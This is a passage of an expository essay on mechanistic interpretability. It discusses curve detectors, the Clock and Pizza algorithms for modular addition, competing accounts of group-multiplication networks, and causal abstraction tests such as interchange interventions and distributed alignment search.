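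The main example is the work of Chris Olah and his colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They synthesised images that strongly activated each unit in the early layers, sorted the units into families, and traced the connections between them. They found a group of units that detect curves. Units that respond to simple stripes feed into units for lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors. The arrangement uses about 50,000 weights, but the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

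They also considered a rival explanation, that the units respond to particular curved objects and not to curves in general. The units still responded when the team changed the fill and colour of artificial curves, which counts against this explanation. One of the team then set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the description, and the resulting curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, meaning that a wrong description would probably have failed it. The test shows that the described arrangement is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that the trained network uses that arrangement, because two circuits can respond alike and work differently. That is less of a concern here because the description came from the trained weights.

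Kästner and Crook argue that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, so methods from biology could succeed on them even though neuroscientists still don't understand the brain after decades of work. Researchers know a network's architecture, training data, learning procedure and all its weights. They can run any experiment with complete precision and see all of its effects. They can even design networks that are easier to take apart. Kästner and Crook tell critics who doubt that networks divide into parts with separate jobs that this is a matter of degree, and that researchers can find out how far a given network divides only by trying. The relevant parts may be circuits or patterns spread over many units, so nobody has to explain 175 billion weights one at a time.

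### What access leaves out

Neuroscientists spend most of their effort finding out what influences what, but the full list of an artificial network's weights and activations already describes its causes. If we use that list as the model, it even satisfies Kaplan and Craver's rule, because every variable maps onto a part. We still can't tell from the list whether the network uses partial products. To find out, we have to decide which activations to group together as one part and how much detail to ignore, which is the hard part of the work when we have full access.

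Craver's test is of limited help with this decision. In a densely connected network, changing almost any unit alters the output a little, and changing the input alters almost every unit, so nearly every unit counts as part of the mechanism. The test becomes useful once someone has proposed a grouping to test.

A well-known study of a microprocessor shows that the problem also arises outside neural networks. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment and check their conclusions against the chip's known design.

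Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to small areas of the brain. Many removals stopped every game and many made no difference, but some stopped only one game. Each transistor does a small job, such as helping to add two digits, that one game happened to depend on, so it would be a mistake to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". They also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although these transistors had no special role in handling brightness. A statistical summary of all the recordings did pick out a few real signals, including the chip's internal clock. None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches instructions, holds numbers in registers and sends them to an arithmetic unit, which is what an engineer would describe first.

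Someone who already had the idea of a register could look for one and, with full access, could probably confirm it, so the study doesn't show that such organisation is impossible to find. But they would have to get the idea from somewhere other than the recordings.

Researchers' choice of tools can also settle part of the question without anyone noticing. Rabiza describes work at Anthropic that divided a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 "features", which are patterns of activation that often correspond to something recognisable, such as legal language or Hebrew text. The researchers chose how many features to look for, and looking for more produced finer ones. Grujičić similarly points out that when researchers compare networks with brains, different measures of similarity pick out different mechanisms. For example, the activity patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) are perfectly correlated,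 but the distance between them is not zero. We therefore treat the overall strength of the activity as irrelevant if we measure similarity by correlation, but not if we measure it by distance.

### Adding on a circle

The best-known success in taking apart a small network involves modular addition, or "clock arithmetic". To add modulo 12, we add as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by 12, so 10 + 3 = 1, as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo the prime 113. Their main network had one attention layer followed by 512 hidden units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

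They claim that the network turns numbers into angles. It places each number $a$ on a circle, at the point with coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. Adding 113 to a number takes it around the circle exactly $k$ times and back to the same point, so the network never has to work out a remainder. It then finds the cosine of $w(a+b)$ with the formula already given for the helix in language models, and the sine with a companion formula:

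$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The cosine and sine are the coordinates of the sum. For each possible answer $c$, the network computes a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only when $c$ is the right answer. With one circle, however, the right answer scores barely higher than some wrong ones. If $k$ is 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, one short of the 113 that make a full turn. The network therefore uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If the circles count equally, the right answer totals 5, and the answer that is 8 too high totals about 1.4.

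Nanda and colleagues support this with four kinds of evidence. The weights and activations rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. Of 56 possible frequencies (values of $k$), only six are noticeable in how the network first encodes its inputs, and later parts make significant use of only five.

They next examined the weights that lead from the hidden units to the scores, and found that the scores depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the hidden units' outputs, two for each circle. The team calculated these sums for every pair of inputs and found that the sums closely matched the cosines and sines of $w(a+b)$. Formulas of the proposed kind also explained 95% of the variation in the network's more than 1.4 million scores.

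The third kind of evidence comes from single units. The activations of 433 of the 512 hidden units largely followed a formula containing products of sines and cosines at one frequency. These products are evidence for the trigonometric formulas, which require the network to multiply information about $a$ by information about $b$.

Finally, they used ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Removing everything except those five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. They also reduced the hidden units' activations to the terms for $a+b$ that the algorithm uses, and the loss fell by 77%, probably because the network computed its answers from those terms and the rest was noise.

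*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the basic idea as representing numbers by rotations and combining the rotations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a different kind of network, an image generator trained on pictures of numbers, also does modular addition by combining waves with trigonometric formulas.

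Because they had found the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could also follow it during training. For about the first 1,400 passes through the training examples, the network memorised its answers. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually built the circles, while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. The memorised answers faded and its accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that. For thousands of passes, then, the network performed both computations, partly memorising and partly adding on circles, and this was hard to tell from its answers.

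### How the parts depend on the analyst

The five circles are hard to see in the ordinary notation because each is spread over many units. Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. All but a few of these waves are close to zero, which makes the circles easy to see.

The same transform misled researchers when they applied it to networks that *multiply* modulo a prime. They found waves of every frequency and no clear pattern, which suggested that these networks used a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from the analysis. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 matches a power of 3. Since 2 matches the second power and 6 the third, we can multiply them by adding 2 and 3 and looking up the fifth power, which gives 5,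 the remainder of 12. If we relabel the inputs by their powers before applying the transform, only a few frequencies are left, and the network turns out to do addition on circles again.

The weights were the same under both analyses, so only the description became tidier. We have good reason to prefer the tidier description, because it has few parts and shows how the network reaches its answer. But this reason again appeals to simplicity, and the mapping rule doesn't favor simpler descriptions. We can translate either description into the other without losing anything.

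### A second way round the circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks that add modulo a prime don't all use the same method. Some use Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, which the paper calls the Clock, and others use a second algorithm, which it calls the Pizza. Because the methods differ, it may matter how we choose a network's parts.

The Pizza also begins by placing the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle, instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 are at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint is at 60°. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4 (modulo 12), and their midpoint is at 240°, on the opposite side of the centre. Both midpoints lie on the same straight line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 4. Each other sum has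 its own line. To find the answer, the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in.

One way to do this is to double the midpoint's angle. Both 60° and 240° then give 120° (after removing a full turn), which is 4's position on the clock. Networks can do this roughly with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$. Hidden units that pass on positive totals and turn negative ones into zero can easily compute an absolute value, since two of them with opposite weights add up to one. The Clock instead needs to multiply its two inputs, which is easier with attention.

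The resulting scores are slightly different:

$$\text{Clock:}\quad \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 1 and 3 it is about 0.87, and for 6 and 10 it is 0.5. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and the factor is 0. The network then cannot use the midpoint to identify the line. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so.

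Zhong and colleagues used these differences to identify the algorithm in two networks trained to add modulo 59: a standard transformer and one whose attention they had fixed so that it treated all inputs alike. If a network uses only the midpoint, moving the point for $a$ slightly should affect the scores in the same way as moving the point for $b$. The two effects were 33% similar in the standard network and 99% similar in the one with fixed attention, where the score of the right answer also depended heavily on the distance between the inputs, as the Pizza predicts. When the team kept only one circle in that network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

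With one circle, the same network got a third of its answers right, because it failed on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle. With three circles it got 91% right, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. The standard transformer got every answer right with three circles. So the difference between the algorithms has practical consequences, although both complete networks got every answer right.

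Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with amounts of attention between the two extremes. With little attention, networks mostly learned the Pizza, and with more they mostly learned the Clock. Wider networks needed more attention to switch to the Clock. Some networks near the boundary may use the Pizza on some circles and the Clock on others. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about a third arranged their numbers in clean circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and their algorithms remain largely unexplained.

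The researchers prove in an appendix that any weighted sum of the coordinates that treats the two points symmetrically equals $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$ times a factor that depends only on $a+b$. They therefore identify the Pizza by its pattern of scores and not by its circuit. The circuits in trained networks are also more complicated than the simple version with absolute values, so "Pizza" refers less to a single algorithm than to a family of mechanisms that the researchers grouped together because they share an effect.

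### Two explanations of the same network

In the next case, two teams disagree about the same kind of network. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the work on modular addition to groups. A group is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, where every combination can be undone. Their main example is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. In the version in *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and must predict the answers for the remaining 8,640.

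Chughtai and colleagues propose that the network assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The network then compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Mathematicians call such an assignment a representation. Rotations are a representation for modular addition, so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case. For five cards, the simplest interesting representation is a single number, which is 1 if the shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another uses four-by-four matrices.

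In their main network, these two representations accounted for essentially all of the weights that encode the inputs and for 85% of the variation in the scores. Of the 128 hidden units, 119 handled the four-by-four matrices, seven handled the even–odd number, and two were always off. Removing the part of the hidden activations that corresponds to the product of the four-by-four matrices made the network worse than guessing. The team also studied six other mathematical groups and concluded that all their networks used the same general algorithm. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different representations.

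Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the hidden units sort shuffles into classes, called cosets, and check which class the combined shuffle belongs to. For example, one class contains every shuffle that puts the fifth card first.

They describe an idealised unit that checks for this class. The first shuffle moves the fifth card to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 and adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, respectively, to the unit's total. The second shuffle moves the card in one of those places to the front and adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, respectively. If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to place 3 and the second takes the card from place 3, the total is zero and the fifth card ends up first. If the second takes the card from place 2 instead, the total is 2, so the unit comes on, indicating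 that another card is first. The unit stays off when the total is negative, but a second unit with the opposite signs comes on in those cases. There are 25 such checks, one for each card in each final place, and together their results identify the combined shuffle.

Both teams examined the weights closely and ran ablations or other causal tests. Part of their disagreement is only about vocabulary, because Chughtai and colleagues' even–odd number is the same thing as Stander and colleagues' units for even and odd shuffles. The larger matrices are also closely related to the cosets. We can write a shuffle of five cards as a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in the first row and fifth column if the fifth card ends up first. The four-by-four representation holds the same information more compactly. The contributions of 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 are weighted sums of the entries of that smaller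 matrix, so a network full of Stander and colleagues' units would also encode its inputs in the way Chughtai and colleagues found.

The remaining disagreement is about how the hidden units combine the two shuffles. To multiply matrices, a network has to multiply entries and add the products, whereas in the coset account the units add two numbers and check whether they cancel. Finding the product of the matrices in the hidden layer doesn't show which account is right, because any method that gives the right answer must leave information about the combined shuffle there. The same difficulty arose with the helix in language models. Stander and colleagues' account seems more informative about what individual units do, while Chughtai and colleagues' makes it easier to see what networks for different groups have in common.

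Chughtai and colleagues counted networks without attention that add modulo 113 among those that multiply matrices. Zhong and colleagues found that a network with fixed attention took midpoints instead of multiplying. If Chughtai and colleagues' networks also take midpoints, they compute the coordinates of the sum (up to a factor), but not by the multiplication that the algorithm specifies.

### One algorithm or several

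Some researchers think the search for different algorithms has gone too far. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks use the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. It finds that hidden units from Pizza networks look like simpler units once we renumber the inputs to suit each unit's frequency.

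The exact theorem is about recovering a number from its remainders. If a number below 15 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, it has to be 8. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in the way 15 uses 3 and 5, but a circle can give an approximate remainder. On the circle with $k = 14$, numbers that are 8 apart sit almost on top of each other, so a number's position is roughly its remainder after dividing by 8. Other circles give other approximate remainders. Only one number fits all of these remainders well, although several may fit any one of them.

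This seems a fair description of why networks use several circles, and it applies whether they combine two points by multiplying coordinates or by taking a midpoint. It also rules out some methods, such as looking up memorised answers or adding digit by digit with carries. But it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong to distinguish two algorithms, because the difference they found is in a step that this more abstract description leaves out.

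Whether two networks perform the same computation therefore depends on how much detail we include:

| What the description includes | A Clock network and a Pizza network | Two Clock networks with different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| The function (addition modulo a prime) | Same | Same |
| Combining several approximate remainders | Same | Same |
| How the network combines two points on a circle | Different | Same |
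| Which circles it uses | Usually different | Usually different |
| All the weights | Different | Different |

A mechanist could answer that the phenomenon we want to explain determines which row is right. To explain why the network with fixed attention is less confident about numbers on opposite sides of a circle, we need the third row, because the second leaves out midpoints. To explain why removing one frequency damages one network and not another, we need the fourth. This is good advice, and it makes many disputes about algorithms easier to resolve. But the network has all of these features at once, and researchers choose which one to explain. Rabiza accepts something similar when he writes that practical considerations and people's interests determine the lowest level of a mechanistic description.

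Kaplan and Craver's rule doesn't narrow the choice much either. An accurate description of a Clock network at any level from the second row down can map onto real parts and causal relations, and each leaves out only what the rows below it add. We can still use the rule to reject the claim that the standard transformer in Zhong and colleagues' experiment works by taking midpoints, and we could do so even if nobody had thought of the Clock.

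## Testing a proposed algorithm by changing the network's internal states

Kaplan and Craver's rule doesn't include a test for whether a model fits a mechanism, but researchers who study artificial networks have developed one. They change part of a network's internal state while it processes an input, make the matching change to the proposed algorithm, and check whether the two still give the same answer. The test is based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. Geiger, Harding and Icard also use this theory to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

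### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for each variable that gives its value from the values of others. A neural network is already a causal model, because each unit is a variable whose value depends on the units that feed into it. We can write most algorithms as causal models too. For a Turing machine, the variables could be the squares of the tape.

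An introduction from the Stanford AI Lab uses an algorithm that adds three numbers by adding the first two to get a subtotal, then adding the third. For 1, 3 and 5, the subtotal is 4 and the total is 9. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes the variables that depend on it. If we set the subtotal to 9, the total becomes 14. The first two inputs no longer affect the total, because we have overridden the rule that computes the subtotal from them. The rule for the total is unchanged.

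Suppose a network also adds three numbers correctly, and we want to know whether it computes the same subtotal. We can't set its subtotal to 9 directly, because we don't know which activations would represent 9. An interchange intervention, or swap for short, instead copies activations from a run on another input. We run the network on 4, 5 and 6 (the source), whose subtotal is 9, and record the activations of the part that we suspect holds the subtotal. Then we run the network on 1, 3 and 5 (the base) and replace that part's activations with the recorded ones. If the part holds the subtotal, the network should output 14. If it holds only the first number, the output should be 12, and if it has no influence, the output should still be 9.

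Swaps can distinguish algorithms that give the same answer to every question. Suppose the base is 23 × 14, with partial products 92 and 230, and the source is 31 × 12, with partial products 62 and 310. If a network adds partial products and we replace its 92 with the source's 62, it should answer 292, which isn't the right answer to either problem. If it uses successive addition and we replace its running total after three steps, 69, with the source's, 93, it should answer 346. Replacing a running total with the source's total from the same step never gives 292.

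Swapping intermediate values between inputs can't distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1). Only x varies, so the intermediate value, whether 2x or x + 1, determines the answer. If the base input is 3 and the source input is 5, both algorithms predict that the network will answer 12 after the swap.

### A definition of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition rests on this condition:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

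Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. $L_i$ is the network after that intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. The alignment map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm.

Under this condition, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if two procedures give the same result for every intervention that $\omega$ covers. In the first, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome. In the second, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm with it.

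An alignment map can involve two steps. First, we describe the activations in new terms without losing information, for instance by replacing two activations with their sum and difference. Then we ignore the new variables that the algorithm doesn't need, group the rest, and treat some of their values as equivalent. A network implements an algorithm if some map of an allowed kind makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open which kinds to allow.

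Like Chalmers's theory, the definition also covers what would happen if somebody changed the system's states, so it doesn't count the rock as adding 5 and 7. Geiger, Harding and Icard present their account as a way to make Chalmers's idea precise.

Strictly, the definition relates one causal model to another, so it applies to a physical object only after somebody has described it as a causal model. Doing this is hard for a brain, but an artificial network's list of weights already provides the description.

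### The same–different task worked by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with the simple algorithm for comparing two pairs of objects. They write its three steps as a circuit of identical gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't. The first two gates check one pair each, and the final gate compares their results. The final gate outputs 1, for "match", if the objects are equal in both pairs or different in both pairs. If we write the objects as 0s and 1s, the input (1, 1, 0, 1) has equal objects in the first pair and different objects in the second. The first gate outputs 1, the second outputs 0, and the final gate outputs 0, for "no match".

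The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit after the inputs turns a negative total into zero, which we can write as $(t)^+$. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1=(x_1-x_2)^+,\quad h_2=(x_2-x_1)^+,\quad h_3=(x_3-x_4)^+,\quad h_4=(x_4-x_3)^+$$

If the first two objects are equal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If not, one of them is 1. The same goes for $h_3$ and $h_4$ and the second pair. The second hidden layer and the output are

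$$k_1=(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)^+,\quad k_2=(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2)^+,\quad k_3=h_1+h_2,\quad k_4=h_3+h_4$$

$$y=(k_1+k_2-0.99\,k_3-0.99\,k_4)^+$$

The alignment map assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to the first gate, and gives the gate the value 1 if they are equal. It assigns $h_3$ and $h_4$ to the second gate by the same rule, and does not use the second hidden layer. It maps the output to "match" if $y$ is 0 or less, and to "no match" otherwise.

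| First pair | Second pair | $h_1+h_2$ | $h_3+h_4$ | $y$ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0 | 0 | 0 | Match |
| Same | Different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | No match |
| Different | Same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | No match |
| Different | Different | 1 | 1 | 0 | Match |

If the last two weights were +0.99 instead of −0.99, the bottom row would give 1.98, and the network would output the wrong answer.

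With inputs of 0 and 1, the network doesn't need $k_3$ and $k_4$, since $k_1 + k_2$ is already 0 for a match and 1 otherwise. They are useful when objects can differ by different amounts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger version of the network, in which two numbers represent each of three shapes. Two of the shapes are about 1.30 apart, and another two are about 1.58 apart. If the network compares these two pairs, each pair contains two different shapes, so the pairs match, but $k_1 + k_2$ is 0.28 instead of 0. Subtracting 0.99 times the sum of the distances brings the total well below zero, and the network answers correctly.

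In this swap, the base input is (1, 1, 0, 1), which gives hidden activations of (0, 0, 0, 1) and an output of 0.01, or "no match". The source input is (1, 0, 0, 0). The values in its first pair differ and those in its second pair are the same, so the output is again "no match". Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source into the base run changes the hidden activations to (1, 0, 0, 1). Then $k_1$ and $k_2$ are 0, $k_3$ and $k_4$ are 1, and the total is −1.98, which the output unit turns into 0. This output means "match", although both original inputs produced "no match".

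We would expect this from the circuit. In the base run, its first gate gives 1 and its second gives 0. In the source run, the first gate gives 0, so swapping in that value makes both gates 0, and the final gate gives 1.

The table's four rows cover every possible swap, because the output depends on the first pair only through $h_1 + h_2$ and on the second only through $h_3 + h_4$, and both sums are always 0 or 1. The larger network has 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for each gate and 531,441 for both gates at once. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues used a computer to confirm that the network and the circuit agree.

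A single swap can show that a proposal is wrong. Suppose someone proposes that $h_1$ and $h_2$ hold the identity of the first object, and that the network does all the comparing later. With the same base and (0, 0, 0, 0) as the source, a swap should then change the first object from 1 to 0. The objects in the first pair would now differ, like those in the second, so the output should become "match". But $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0 for both inputs, so the swap changes nothing and the network still outputs "no match".

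### Looking in directions instead of units

That network was designed so that each gate has its own units. Training doesn't usually produce such a clear separation, and a search for the right units can fail even in a very simple network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs and two hidden units:

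$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". The proposed algorithm first copies the two inputs into separate variables and then combines them. If $h_1$ is the copy of the first input, replacing its value on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1) should make the network output "true". But $h_1$ becomes 0.60 while $h_2$ stays at 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

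The network does contain the two copies, but each is spread across both units. The point $(h_1, h_2)$ is the input point $(x_1, x_2)$ rotated by 20 degrees. Undoing the rotation gives two new variables: $0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$, which always equals $x_1$, and $-0.34\,h_1 + 0.94\,h_2$, which always equals $x_2$. If we swap the first of these and then convert back to ordinary activations, the network answers "true", as predicted. The first test failed because we had assumed that each variable has its own unit.

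The idea is the same in larger layers, where the axes have many more dimensions. Researchers look for directions, each a weighted sum of activations, and swap the values along them.

### The test as a procedure

Someone who wants to apply this to a trained network goes through five steps.

1. **Write the algorithm as a causal model.** The researcher has to commit to intermediate variables, such as "the first pair is the same". *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes the whole approach as "what-then-where", because the algorithm comes first and the search for it second.
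2. **Choose where to look.** This means picking a layer and deciding how many directions each variable may take up. In the original method researchers find that number by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies the method to a language model called Alpaca, introduces a version that learns it.
3. **Learn the alignment map.** The network's weights stay fixed. A computer starts with an arbitrary rotation of the layer's axes and adjusts it by gradient descent, so that the network's answers after swaps come closer to the algorithm's. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this distributed alignment search.
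4. **Swap activations.** For each base and source, the researcher rotates both sets of activations, replaces the chosen directions in the base with those from the source, and rotates the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P_{\text{keep}}\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_{\text{swap}}\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

5. **Score the result on new inputs.** The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's answer is the one that the algorithm predicts.

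In the formula, $R$ is the rotation, $P_{\text{swap}}$ selects the directions assigned to the variable, and $P_{\text{keep}}$ selects the rest. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the same procedure with any learnable, reversible function in place of the rotation, and with some directions set aside for activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

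The third step makes the method practical. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 32, and even trying them all would miss variables that share units. Gradient descent found a rotation in less than ten minutes on one graphics card. But the researcher has trained that rotation to make the algorithm fit, so the last step requires inputs that were not used in the training.

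### What the score means

A perfect score means that every swap had the predicted effect on the answer. Trained networks rarely achieve this on complicated tasks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that, for large language models, researchers in practice aim for approximate abstraction. The score measures how close the approximation is. A network can do its task perfectly and still score badly. If the source input is always the same as the base input, the score equals the network's ordinary accuracy, so only swaps between different inputs provide extra information.

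Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. Suppose half of all pairs are "same" pairs, so that a swap changes the first pair's relation half the time. If we swap activations that have no influence, the network never changes its answer. That is correct half the time, so the score is 50%. A score of 75% might mean that the network always keeps its answer when it should, but changes it only half the time when it should. It might also mean that the network is right three quarters of the time in both situations. To find out, we would have to score the swaps that should change the answer separately from those that shouldn't.

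A middling score has several possible explanations. The algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right but carried out in another layer, or researchers may have used too simple a map to find it. The network may also follow the algorithm with some exceptions, such as misjudging a circle and a squashed circle, although a single exception would lower the score very little. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues let researchers decide how high a score has to be, but suggest that safety might require a perfect score on some inputs.

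Even a perfect score is slightly weaker than the definition, because the score compares only final answers, while the condition in symbols covers all of the algorithm's variables. Erik Jenner and colleagues give an extreme example in a comparison of several such tests, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. If a network and an algorithm both give the same constant output for every input, every swap has the predicted effect, whatever steps the algorithm contains. More generally, an algorithm can include steps that never affect its answer without lowering its score. Preferring simpler algorithms would remove some of these steps, but Jenner and colleagues don't know whether it would remove all of them.

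They also describe two other tests. In causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research developed, researchers make only those swaps that should not change the answer. For the base (1, 1, 0, 1), they could take $h_1$ and $h_2$ from any input whose first two values also equal each other. In the other test, researchers check each step of the algorithm against the next one, rather than checking only the final answer. Jenner and colleagues think each of the three tests probably accepts some explanations that another rejects.

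### A trained network on the same task

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to determine whether two pairs of objects match, using a list of random numbers to represent each object. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network made no mistakes, even on objects that weren't in the training data. The researchers then tested three proposed algorithms, each of which solves the task perfectly. The first computes the relation in each pair and then compares the two relations, like the three-gate circuit. The second computes only the first pair's relation as a separate step, and the third keeps track of only the first object.

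| Intermediate values in the algorithm | Score after a learned rotation | Best score in a search over blocks of units | Score for the units nearest the learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relations in both pairs | 0.88–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| The relation in the first pair | 0.85–0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

These scores are for the first hidden layer, and the ranges cover different layer sizes and numbers of directions. Chance is 0.50. No group of units the researchers tried came close to matching the circuit, but after a rotation the match was perfect or nearly perfect.

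The comparison has two limitations. First, the search over units tried only blocks of neighbouring units, and it missed at least one better choice, because the units nearest the learned directions scored 0.73. Second, the researchers measured the published scores on the same examples they used to learn the rotations, and reported the best of three attempts. This probably makes little difference here, because a rotation of 32 activations has only 496 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise much of 640,000 examples.

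In the second layer, the scores for both relations fell to between 0.51 and 0.67, and in the third they were close to chance. We would expect this if the network has by then mostly combined the two relations into an answer. Someone who had looked only at the last layer would therefore have rejected the right algorithm.

The circuit could also get a perfect score before the network had compared any objects. This would happen if the first hidden layer only stored copies of all four objects, because swapping both members of the first pair would also transfer their relation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore searched the directions they had assigned to the first pair's relation for a part that carried the first object's identity. The scores were 0.50 or 0.51, so the directions appear to carry the relation without the objects.

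A second experiment shows that this check is necessary. BERT, a language model from Google, was used to classify whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", but when both sentences contain "not", the implication can run the other way. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, this algorithm scored 1.00. But the directions for the second variable split almost perfectly into one part for each word, with scores of 0.97 or 0.98. The directions that seemed to record whether one word implies the other therefore only recorded the two words themselves.

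They also ran the search on untrained networks, whose answers were right half the time. In small networks, the search couldn't raise the score above chance. When the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 input numbers, the score rose, even though these networks had not learned the task. With enough units to choose from, gradient descent can find directions that happen to have the right effects. Current language models have very large layers, so a good score for a learned map means less there than in a network with 32 hidden units.

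### A circuit that passes only with help

Rotations are mild as alignment maps go. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a second circuit to show what happens if we allow more. It solves the same task, but with different gates:

- The first gate, $D_1$, gives 1 if objects one and two are the same.
- The second gate, $D_2$, looks at all four objects and gives 1 if the two pairs match.
- The output copies $D_2$.

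This circuit never compares objects three and four as a separate step, and $D_1$ has no effect on anything, so it seems wrong to say that the circuit runs the three-gate algorithm. But we can recover the original circuit's variables from it. $D_1$ equals the original first gate, and the original second gate is 1 exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. For (1, 1, 0, 1), $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, so the original second gate is 0, which is correct because objects three and four differ. The recoding loses no information, so it could be part of an alignment map.

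For the input (1, 0, 0, 1), the values in each pair differ, so both gates in the original circuit are 0 and the answer is "match". Setting the first gate to 1 while the second stays at 0 changes the answer to "no match". In the second circuit, setting $D_1$ to 1 doesn't change the output, because the output still copies $D_2$, which is 1.

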